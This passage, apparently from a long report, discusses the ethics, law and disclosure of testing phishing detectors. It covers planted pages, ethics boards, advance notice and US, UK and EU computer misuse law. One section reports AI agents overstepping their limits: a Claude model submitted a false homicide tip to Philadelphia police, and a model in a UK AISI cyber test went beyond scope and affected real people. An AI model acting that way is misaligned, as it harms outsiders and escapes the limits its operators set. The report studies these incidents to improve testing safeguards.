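If 2% of the visits already involve the method, that is 96 a day. Suppose publication raises the share to 5%, or 240 a day, and the detector's maker repairs the weakness after 30 days. That makes 7,200 visits, as many as the unpublished method would have caused in 75 days. Publication therefore leaves fewer people exposed only if the weakness would otherwise have lasted longer than 75 days. If no criminal knows the method or would ever have found it, publishing it before a repair can only do harm.

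Dittrich and colleagues added the principle of respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should check which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. Oest and colleagues disclosed the weaknesses they found to the organisations concerned, including the link-shortening company bit.ly, which had become worse at blocking malicious links during the study. Bit.ly never replied, so disclosing a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

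### What an ethics board can overlook

Under the American rules that most universities follow, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. PhishTime collected data about blocklists, so a board that asked only whether the study had human subjects could reasonably answer no and never consider the passer-by, the analyst or the bank.

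Dittrich and colleagues propose asking instead whether the research has "human-harming potential". They argue that this fits the rules' purpose of protecting people whom research might harm, whether or not they are its subjects. They note that "intervention" already includes manipulating a person's environment, which could include their computer. A board could therefore apply the rules to some of these cases by reading the existing definition more broadly.

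Oversights are more likely because many computer scientists believe that they don't do human-subjects research and never approach a review board. Boards also often lack technical expertise, so they may approve a study without noticing that it carries more than minimal risk. For example, a board might see from an application that a page stores no passwords but not think to ask where the reports will go, who will read them and whether anyone can withdraw them.

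The definition can also direct attention to the wrong part of a study. The students who judged Miao and colleagues' altered pages were human subjects, but they were unlikely to experience anything worse than boredom. Publishing the attack involved no human subjects but could have affected far more people.

### Realism against safety

*Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) sets two requirements for a study of how often people fall for phishing. The study must not put participants at risk, and they or someone acting for them must be able to verify this. It must also be accurate, meaning that its success rate matches that of a real attack. These requirements can conflict because any change that makes the experiment safer may also make it look different to participants.

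Telling people about a test can change its results. In a quiz by the company Mailfrontier, people correctly identified 83% of the phishing emails but only 52% of the legitimate ones. Mailfrontier concluded that people assume an email is fake when in doubt. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz argued that the quiz shows only that people are suspicious when they know they are being tested, and that participants must not know about a study until it is over.

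Their own experiment used a large auction site, which they left unnamed on legal advice. They sent its users emails that looked like questions from buyers. Each email had a forged sender, and in the most realistic version its link looked suspicious but led to the site's real login page. Anyone who answered must have logged in, so the researchers could count the people who had trusted the link without handling any passwords. About 11% (give or take 3 percentage points) did so.

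The design protects passwords very well, but it doesn't quite meet the standard of no risk. The researchers sent questions to 93 users to link their account names to their email addresses, and 44 revealed an address by replying. Automated searches produced another 237 pairs. If the list of 281 pairs had leaked, a real phisher could have used it. The sellers who replied also spent time answering questions from fake buyers.

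This kind of deception normally calls for a debriefing. Dittrich and colleagues describe an argument that researchers may use to avoid one: learning that researchers had tricked them could hurt people more than a real attack would. That may sometimes be true, but it also conveniently spares the researchers from facing complaints. Dittrich and colleagues leave the board to weigh the argument.

The auction-site study's method doesn't work for testing detectors. A detector that followed the link would have found a genuine login page and correctly let it through. To test a detector, a researcher needs a page that looks like phishing to a machine, so the page may also fool a person. The safest solution is to keep people away from the page, whereas the auction-site study needed them to see its email.

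Researchers who watch real attacks don't have to plant anything, but they face another dilemma. If they don't interfere, more people lose their passwords. If they do, the phisher may notice and change tactics, which spoils the measurements. When Oest and colleagues observed criminals' pages for PhishTime, they reported the unblocked ones. They gave up the chance to see how long those pages would have lasted without a report, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

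### What each safeguard cost

Most of the studies described so far used at least one safeguard. The table compares seven by what they protected and how they limited the test.

| Safeguard | Study | Whom it protects | Realism it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that store nothing | Oest and colleagues | People who reach the page | Very little for a crawler, which can't see what the server keeps. No victims, so no complaints from them to speed up blocking |
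| Pages on a local server | Pourmohamad and colleagues | Passers-by, hosts and analysts | No crawler visits, user reports or blocklisting. The researchers also had to change the browser's code |
| Details of the attack left out of the paper | Miao and colleagues | Users of the detector | None in the test itself, but other researchers can't fully check or repeat it |
| Fictional organisations and people | Tan and colleagues | Real companies and their customers | No genuine company or sender for the email agent to check against |
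| No emails sent | Tan and colleagues | Recipients and mail providers | No mail filter in the way, and drafted replies in place of completed actions |
| Saved copies of real phishing pages | Ji and Kim | Passers-by, hosts and analysts | A third of the reported addresses were unreachable. A saved page can't change its behaviour for different visitors |
| A suspicious-looking link to a genuine site | Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz | Recipients' passwords | No phishing page for a detector to catch |

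Discarding passwords takes so little effort that there is hardly ever a good reason not to do it. Researchers can discard them on the server without any visible sign, but removing the form's destination from the page would change something that some detectors examine.

A local server costs much more, but it is the right choice for testing whether a model in the browser recognises an altered page.

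Ji and Kim could not reach a third of the addresses (148,474 of 445,011) because of server shutdowns and network errors. Short-lived pages were probably more likely to disappear before the crawler arrived, so a collection of saved pages may leave out the fastest-moving scams. Testers who want to avoid planting pages have to accept this bias or crawl the addresses sooner.

Withholding material is the hardest safeguard to evaluate. Tan and colleagues withheld the phishing emails their system wrote but released the instructions that generate such emails. They acknowledge that a determined person could produce similar emails, and say that withholding them adds friction but is not a complete safeguard. They justify publication partly by arguing that anyone who can repeatedly query commercial models and score the answers already has the basic capability. This is a good defence of describing the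 method but a weaker one of releasing the finished instructions, which would save an attacker the work of searching for them.

None of the safeguards in the table protects defenders' time once someone has reported a live page. Researchers can reduce the time lost only by planting fewer pages or by telling defenders which ones to ignore, and if they choose to tell defenders, they must also decide when.

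### Should the detector's maker know in advance?

Advance notice can change what a tester is trying to measure. A company that knows which pages are coming can give them extra attention, even without meaning to cheat, much as people in Mailfrontier's quiz became suspicious of everything. Phishers don't give notice, and users need to know how well the detector works on an ordinary day. Companies also have a commercial interest in the result, and the figures they publish about themselves are hard to check. If outsiders needed every company's agreement, the weakest products might never be tested. Dittrich and colleagues partly agree, writing that requiring unanimous consent could make beneficial research impossible.

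Past findings from unannounced tests also count in favour of live testing. PayPal apparently didn't know that its crawler was failing until PhishTime exposed the problem. APWG justifies its proposed monitoring of blocklists by arguing that tricks that work for a few gangs can quickly spread to the rest. An increase of about 0.3% in reports is a small burden compared with that danger.

One argument against unannounced tests is that the tester can't see their effects inside the organisation. A planted page might take up an analyst's afternoon, trigger a takedown or enter a training set. Only the detector's maker could repair any of this damage, and it can't do so if it doesn't know which pages are fake. Dittrich and colleagues consider it undesirable to go ahead with risky research unless the organisations involved are at least aware of it, because keeping them unaware may lead to greater harm.

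Tests that are negligible individually could cause harm collectively. One careful team adds pages equal to 0.3% of the attacks reported to APWG in a busy month of 2018, but a hundred teams of the same size would plant about 31,800 pages a month, or 28%. Analysts would learn that many reports are tests and might respond more slowly to all of them.

Testing without notice seems easier to justify when the test is small and the pages are harmless, because the possible damage is modest and mostly reversible if the researchers hand over a list of their addresses soon afterwards. Advance notice is the better choice when a test sends emails to strangers, uses someone else's server, or could set off an emergency response, because a list delivered later can't restore what people have lost.

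Surprise may also matter less than supporters of unannounced tests think. Two of PhishTime's eight authors worked for PayPal, and the test still found PayPal's own crawler failing. Oest and colleagues told Google, Microsoft and others about PhishFarm's preliminary results from 2017, yet the full test in 2018 still found the gap in mobile protection. These companies may have known that tests were possible without knowing which pages belonged to one. A tester could aim for the same situation by telling a company that a test will take place within some period but keeping the addresses and exact dates secret.

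### Testers that act on their own

AI agents can now carry out much of this work, which makes the problem of scale more pressing. The query attack by Montaruli and colleagues needed about 30 attempts per page in the laboratory. At that rate, an agent testing 200 seed pages against a live blocklist would have to plant about 6,000 pages, more than twice as many as PhishTime planted in nine months.

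An agent may also do things its operators never intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. None of the published examples concerned phishing detectors, but one closely resembles a false phishing report. On July 18, 2026, a model asked to make up tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder.

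Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". People also report phishing pages through web forms, so an agent testing detectors under the same rules could have sent false reports to Google or a bank. A list of forbidden actions protects only against those that somebody anticipated. A list of permitted websites would be safer because it would limit where unanticipated mistakes could happen.

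Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. In this one, the police website had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police took it more seriously. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later, and that they said in a statement that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Testers and the people who receive their false reports may disagree about how harmful a test was, which is a good reason not to leave that judgement to the testers alone.

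A test on a simulated target can still harm outsiders if the agent being tested has internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked a model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has turned off live access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

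Cutting off an AI agent's internet access limits an automated phishing test in the same way that using a local server limits a manual one. The agent could still alter pages and try them on a detector running on the same machine. For a live test, it could prepare the pages and let a person decide which ones go online and who receives the reports. That would be slower, but at PhishTime's pace the person would have to approve only about ten pages a day.

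## Law, disclosure and permission to test

A person who approves each of an agent's test pages can prevent some accidents, but can't give permission on behalf of the bank whose login page the agent copied or the company whose detector it is testing. Whether a tester needs permission from either depends on whose computers and property the test uses.

### Which rules apply to which test

Computer misuse laws mainly prohibit using other people's computers without permission. A planted page raises this problem less than we might expect, because the tester rents the server it sits on and the detector's crawlers come to it.

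Copying the page is a bigger legal risk. The bank's logo is its trademark, and the bank probably holds copyright in the page. California's Anti-Phishing Act of 2005 also forbids posing online as a business, without its approval, to get people to provide identifying information. The law covers the request itself, so discarding the passwords might not be a defence. Oest and colleagues had PayPal's permission to imitate its pages, which largely removed these risks.

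Hosting companies usually ban phishing pages in their terms, and many would not make an exception for harmless ones. Since April 2024, ICANN, the organisation that oversees the domain name system, has required registrars of .com and other generic domains to act on good evidence of phishing. If a test page is taken down after an hour, researchers can't tell whether a browser would eventually have blocked it.

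| Test | Whose computers it uses | Rules most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Running an extracted model offline | The tester's | Software licence, copyright and trade secrets |
| Planting an imitation page | The tester's rented server | Trademark, copyright, anti-phishing laws, and the terms of the host and registrar |
| Querying a commercial detector | The maker's | Terms of service, and computer misuse law if the maker withdraws permission |
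| Emailing test messages to one's own accounts | The mail provider's | Terms of service, especially on malicious content |
| Putting a page on a hacked website | A stranger's | Computer misuse law, which clearly forbids it |

### What US law forbids and what prosecutors decline to pursue

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and, in some cases, exceeding the access one has. The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person commits this offence by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad reason. It left open whether only technical barriers can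 put something off limits or whether a contract can too.

Under the US Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, dated May 19, 2022, federal prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. The policy gives the example of creating fictional accounts on a rental website. A tester who broke a commercial detector's terms by opening several accounts to query it would probably be in a similar position. But if the company then sent a clear written demand to stop, and the tester received and understood it, prosecutors would treat any further access as unauthorised.

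Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid any harm to people, and use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. A careless live test could fail the harm condition even if the tester meant well. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the department had long followed this approach informally.

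The policy did not change the law. It is guidance for the department's own lawyers and says that it creates no rights a defendant could enforce in court. The department can also rewrite it without Congress. The Act carries civil as well as criminal penalties, as Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* notes, so a company may be able to sue a tester whom prosecutors do not charge. State prosecutors also have their own computer crime laws.

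A company can also sue for breach of contract. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued the testing laboratory NSS Labs, partly on that ground, and tried to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's product. A federal judge refused to block publication. The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS withdrew the result.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no defence for security research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly.

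The proposal that followed was narrow. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published in May 2026, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. It would apply only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people had this accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector.

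Such a defence would do little for people who test phishing detectors. Planting a page and querying a detector may not count as scanning. Even if they did, a tester who had to stop at the first page that got through could show that evasion is possible but not properly measure how often it happens. Accredited researchers would also have to run the tests personally, and the proposal didn't address whether they could use AI agents.

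On December 9, 2026, the government again promised a defence, this time as part of its National Cyber Action Plan. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) adds that the government has yet to publish the bill that would contain the defence, so the old law still applies. British prosecutors can decide that a case isn't in the public interest. The Record describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network. The officer said not to worry, because prosecution wouldn't be in the public interest. Researchers can rely on this much less than on the American policy, which is at least in writing and defines good faith.

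A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems sets a minimum that each member state puts into its own criminal code. States must punish people who get past a security measure to access a system without the right to do so, at least when the case is not minor. The directive's preamble says this should not apply to people without criminal intent, such as people a company has asked to test its systems. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires every state to appoint a body that can mediate between the finder of a vulnerability and the product's maker, but it only encourages states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers.

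Legal protection for researchers varies by country. Belgium has had a legal exemption since 2023, but researchers must promptly report what they find and may not publish it without the consent of the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal added an exemption in December 2025 that excludes certain techniques, including phishing. Anyone planning to plant test pages there would need legal advice on whether a harmless imitation counts as phishing.

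The CyberUp Campaign argues that Britain has fallen behind other countries in protecting researchers, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026). Industry figures quoted by The Record name Germany among the countries with less restrictive laws. But Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues call for changes to German criminal law in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society. They also examine the risks that trade secret and copyright law create for people who look for flaws.

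### What happened after the makers were told

The gap in mobile protection that PhishFarm exposed took years to close. Oest and colleagues disclosed their first findings after tests in mid-2017 and later worked with Google to fix it. Mobile protection improved greatly, but Pourmohamad and colleagues found in May 2020 that part of the gap remained. Desktop Chrome blocked nearly all the filtered pages they had reported, while Chrome on phones blocked almost none in four of the five groups.

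In February 2021 the researchers told the Chrome team about this gap and the content model's weaknesses. The team agreed with the findings and said it was working on better detection in the browser. Chrome's detection had improved somewhat by 2023. Their disclosure may have sped up the changes, but Google might have made them anyway.

Pourmohamad and colleagues also concluded that coverage on phones and desktops had become consistent by April 2023, when the counts matched in all seven groups of pages. This match is weaker evidence of a repair than it seems, because the 2020 gap mainly affected filtered pages that the researchers had reported to Google, and in 2023 they didn't report any. Chrome blocked hardly any filtered pages on either type of device in the 2023 test, so there was almost nothing to compare.

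They published their study in July 2024, more than three years after telling Google, whereas many security researchers give a company about 90 days before publishing. The longer wait let them measure what had changed, but meanwhile Chrome's users could not know how much the model missed.

The Proofpoint case followed a more formal route. The CVE entry for its mail filter appeared on March 30, 2020, and Proofpoint replied with a severity score on the standard scale, CVSS. The formula adds a number for the damage an attack does to a number for how easy it is, and rounds up:

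1.41 + 2.22 = 3.63, which becomes 3.7 (low)

Proofpoint counted a small loss of confidentiality, presumably because the email headers revealed the filter's scores, and no loss of integrity, meaning that the attack would not corrupt anything. Counting a wrongly delivered email as a small loss of integrity would raise the first number to 2.51 and the score to 4.8, which is medium. Neither version reflects how many malicious emails would get through, which most customers would want to know.

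The company also classed the available remedy, a change of settings, as temporary, and it listed no patch.

### Can a blind spot be reported as a bug?

A bug report normally leads to a patch. The maker reproduces the fault, changes the code and checks that the same steps no longer cause it. The mobile gap fitted this process because a faulty interface caused it. Flaws that let a file skip a security check also fit, and Microsoft has issued CVE entries and patches for several of these in SmartScreen.

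A model that tends to miss a certain kind of altered page is harder to patch. Its maker can retrain it on examples, but the new model may still miss similar pages or start to flag legitimate ones. The maker could also blocklist the addresses in the report, which would make the problem seem solved without improving the model. Some weaknesses have a more general fix, such as the scrambling step that Google added to Gmail's file scanner.

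A tester could make such a report more useful by including a conditional success rate and measuring it again on fresh pages before publication. Suppose an attack works 80% of the time and the maker says it has halved that. By the formula used earlier for planted pages, the number of usable pages (ones that the detector catches unaltered) needed in each test is about

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 20

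Twenty is a small enough number that a maker and a tester could easily agree on a retest, although it would miss smaller improvements.

It is unclear whether bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, cover blind spots in phishing detectors. In 2023 Google published criteria for AI bugs that accepted cases in which an attacker could reliably make a security control misclassify something and abuse the result. A repeatable way past a phishing detector seems to qualify. But when Google launched an AI bounty programme in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says, and asked people to report those through the product. A wrong verdict from a language model could arguably be in or out of scope. A limited search didn't establish whether current programmes at Google or other companies accept such reports. A programme's rules often give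 researchers permission to test whatever is in scope, so if a blind spot is out of scope, the tester may lack permission as well as payment.

EU law raises a similar question. New duties for makers of connected products under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on September 11, 2026 (Flack, 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*). The Act, which also covers browsers, requires a maker to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition alone doesn't clearly exclude phishing pages that get past a browser's detector, although this happens every day and regulators can hardly want a warning about each one.

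### Four ways to get permission

Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty if the detector's maker or an established testing scheme gives them access, but either arrangement limits what they can learn or publish.

| Arrangement | What it can measure | Who controls publication | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study with the maker | The whole live system, including scores and causes that outsiders can't see | Both sides, and the maker may have a veto | The maker wants a good result, and its staff may be among the authors |
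| Private copy of the detector | One model's misses and false alarms, on as many pages as the tester likes | Whoever the licence names | The maker chooses the version and threshold |
| Rate-limited test interface | The current server's verdicts on pages the tester chooses | The tester, unless the terms forbid it | The maker sees every query and can end access |
| Accredited product test | Protection across several products, usually against real threats | The laboratory, or the client if the test is private | Makers may pay the laboratory and help write the standards |

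The Gmail study by Nasr and colleagues shows the benefits and drawbacks of working with a detector's maker. The Gmail team gave permission in advance, helped with the repair and approved publication. Outsiders could not have explained the failure as well or got a repair deployed before the paper came out. But if the team could have refused approval, readers can't know how many less flattering studies never appeared. Joint studies can still embarrass a participant, as PhishTime embarrassed PayPal. A maker could reduce doubt about unpublished studies by agreeing before the test that the researchers may publish whatever they find after a fixed delay.

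A private copy of the detector would be best for measuring conditional success rates, but it would leave out the blocklist and any evidence that the maker's servers add. If it leaked, attackers could also use it as a perfect surrogate. The maker could keep the copy on its own computer and let the tester submit pages there, but then the tester would have to trust that the copy matches the deployed detector.

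Judging from figures in earlier studies, a test interface that allowed enough queries to measure evasion would probably also allow enough to copy the model. Measuring a success rate of about 80% to within five points takes some 246 usable pages. If a query attack tries 30 versions of each page, the test needs 7,380 queries. Becker and colleagues' full pool for training surrogates had 7,282 texts, so a limit that allowed this test would also allow someone to build a surrogate. The detector's maker would have to rely on knowing who its testers are and what they have agreed to. A limited search found no phishing detector whose maker offers outsiders either a private copy or an interface of this kind.

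Accredited tests already exist. AMTSO's standard requires laboratories to announce a test and its plan in advance and to let the makers comment on both the plan and the results. Makers can then point out a wrongly configured product before anyone publishes a misleading score. These tests usually use real phishing, so they can compare products but can't isolate the effect of an alteration.

### What conferences require

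Academic researchers must also meet the ethics rules of the conferences that publish their work. Since its 2025 meeting, USENIX Security has required every submission to discuss ethics, even if the research has no human subjects. This covers studies like PhishTime, which a university ethics board might consider outside its remit. In recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors whose work might put people at risk to say whether an ethics board approved it and how they protected those affected. It also suggests telling makers about a vulnerability 45 to 90 days before publication. That may be long enough for a software patch, but a maker might need longer to retrain a detector and check it for false alarms. Both conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and both revise their rules from year to year.

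Nasr and colleagues' ethics statement covers permission, real users, the repair and approval to publish. They released their defence code but withheld the attack code, though universities can request it. A study with planted pages would have to cover more, including who received the reports, how the researchers kept the public away and when they took the pages down. Reviewers normally see such a statement only after the test, so refusing to publish the results would not undo any harm to passers-by or analysts.
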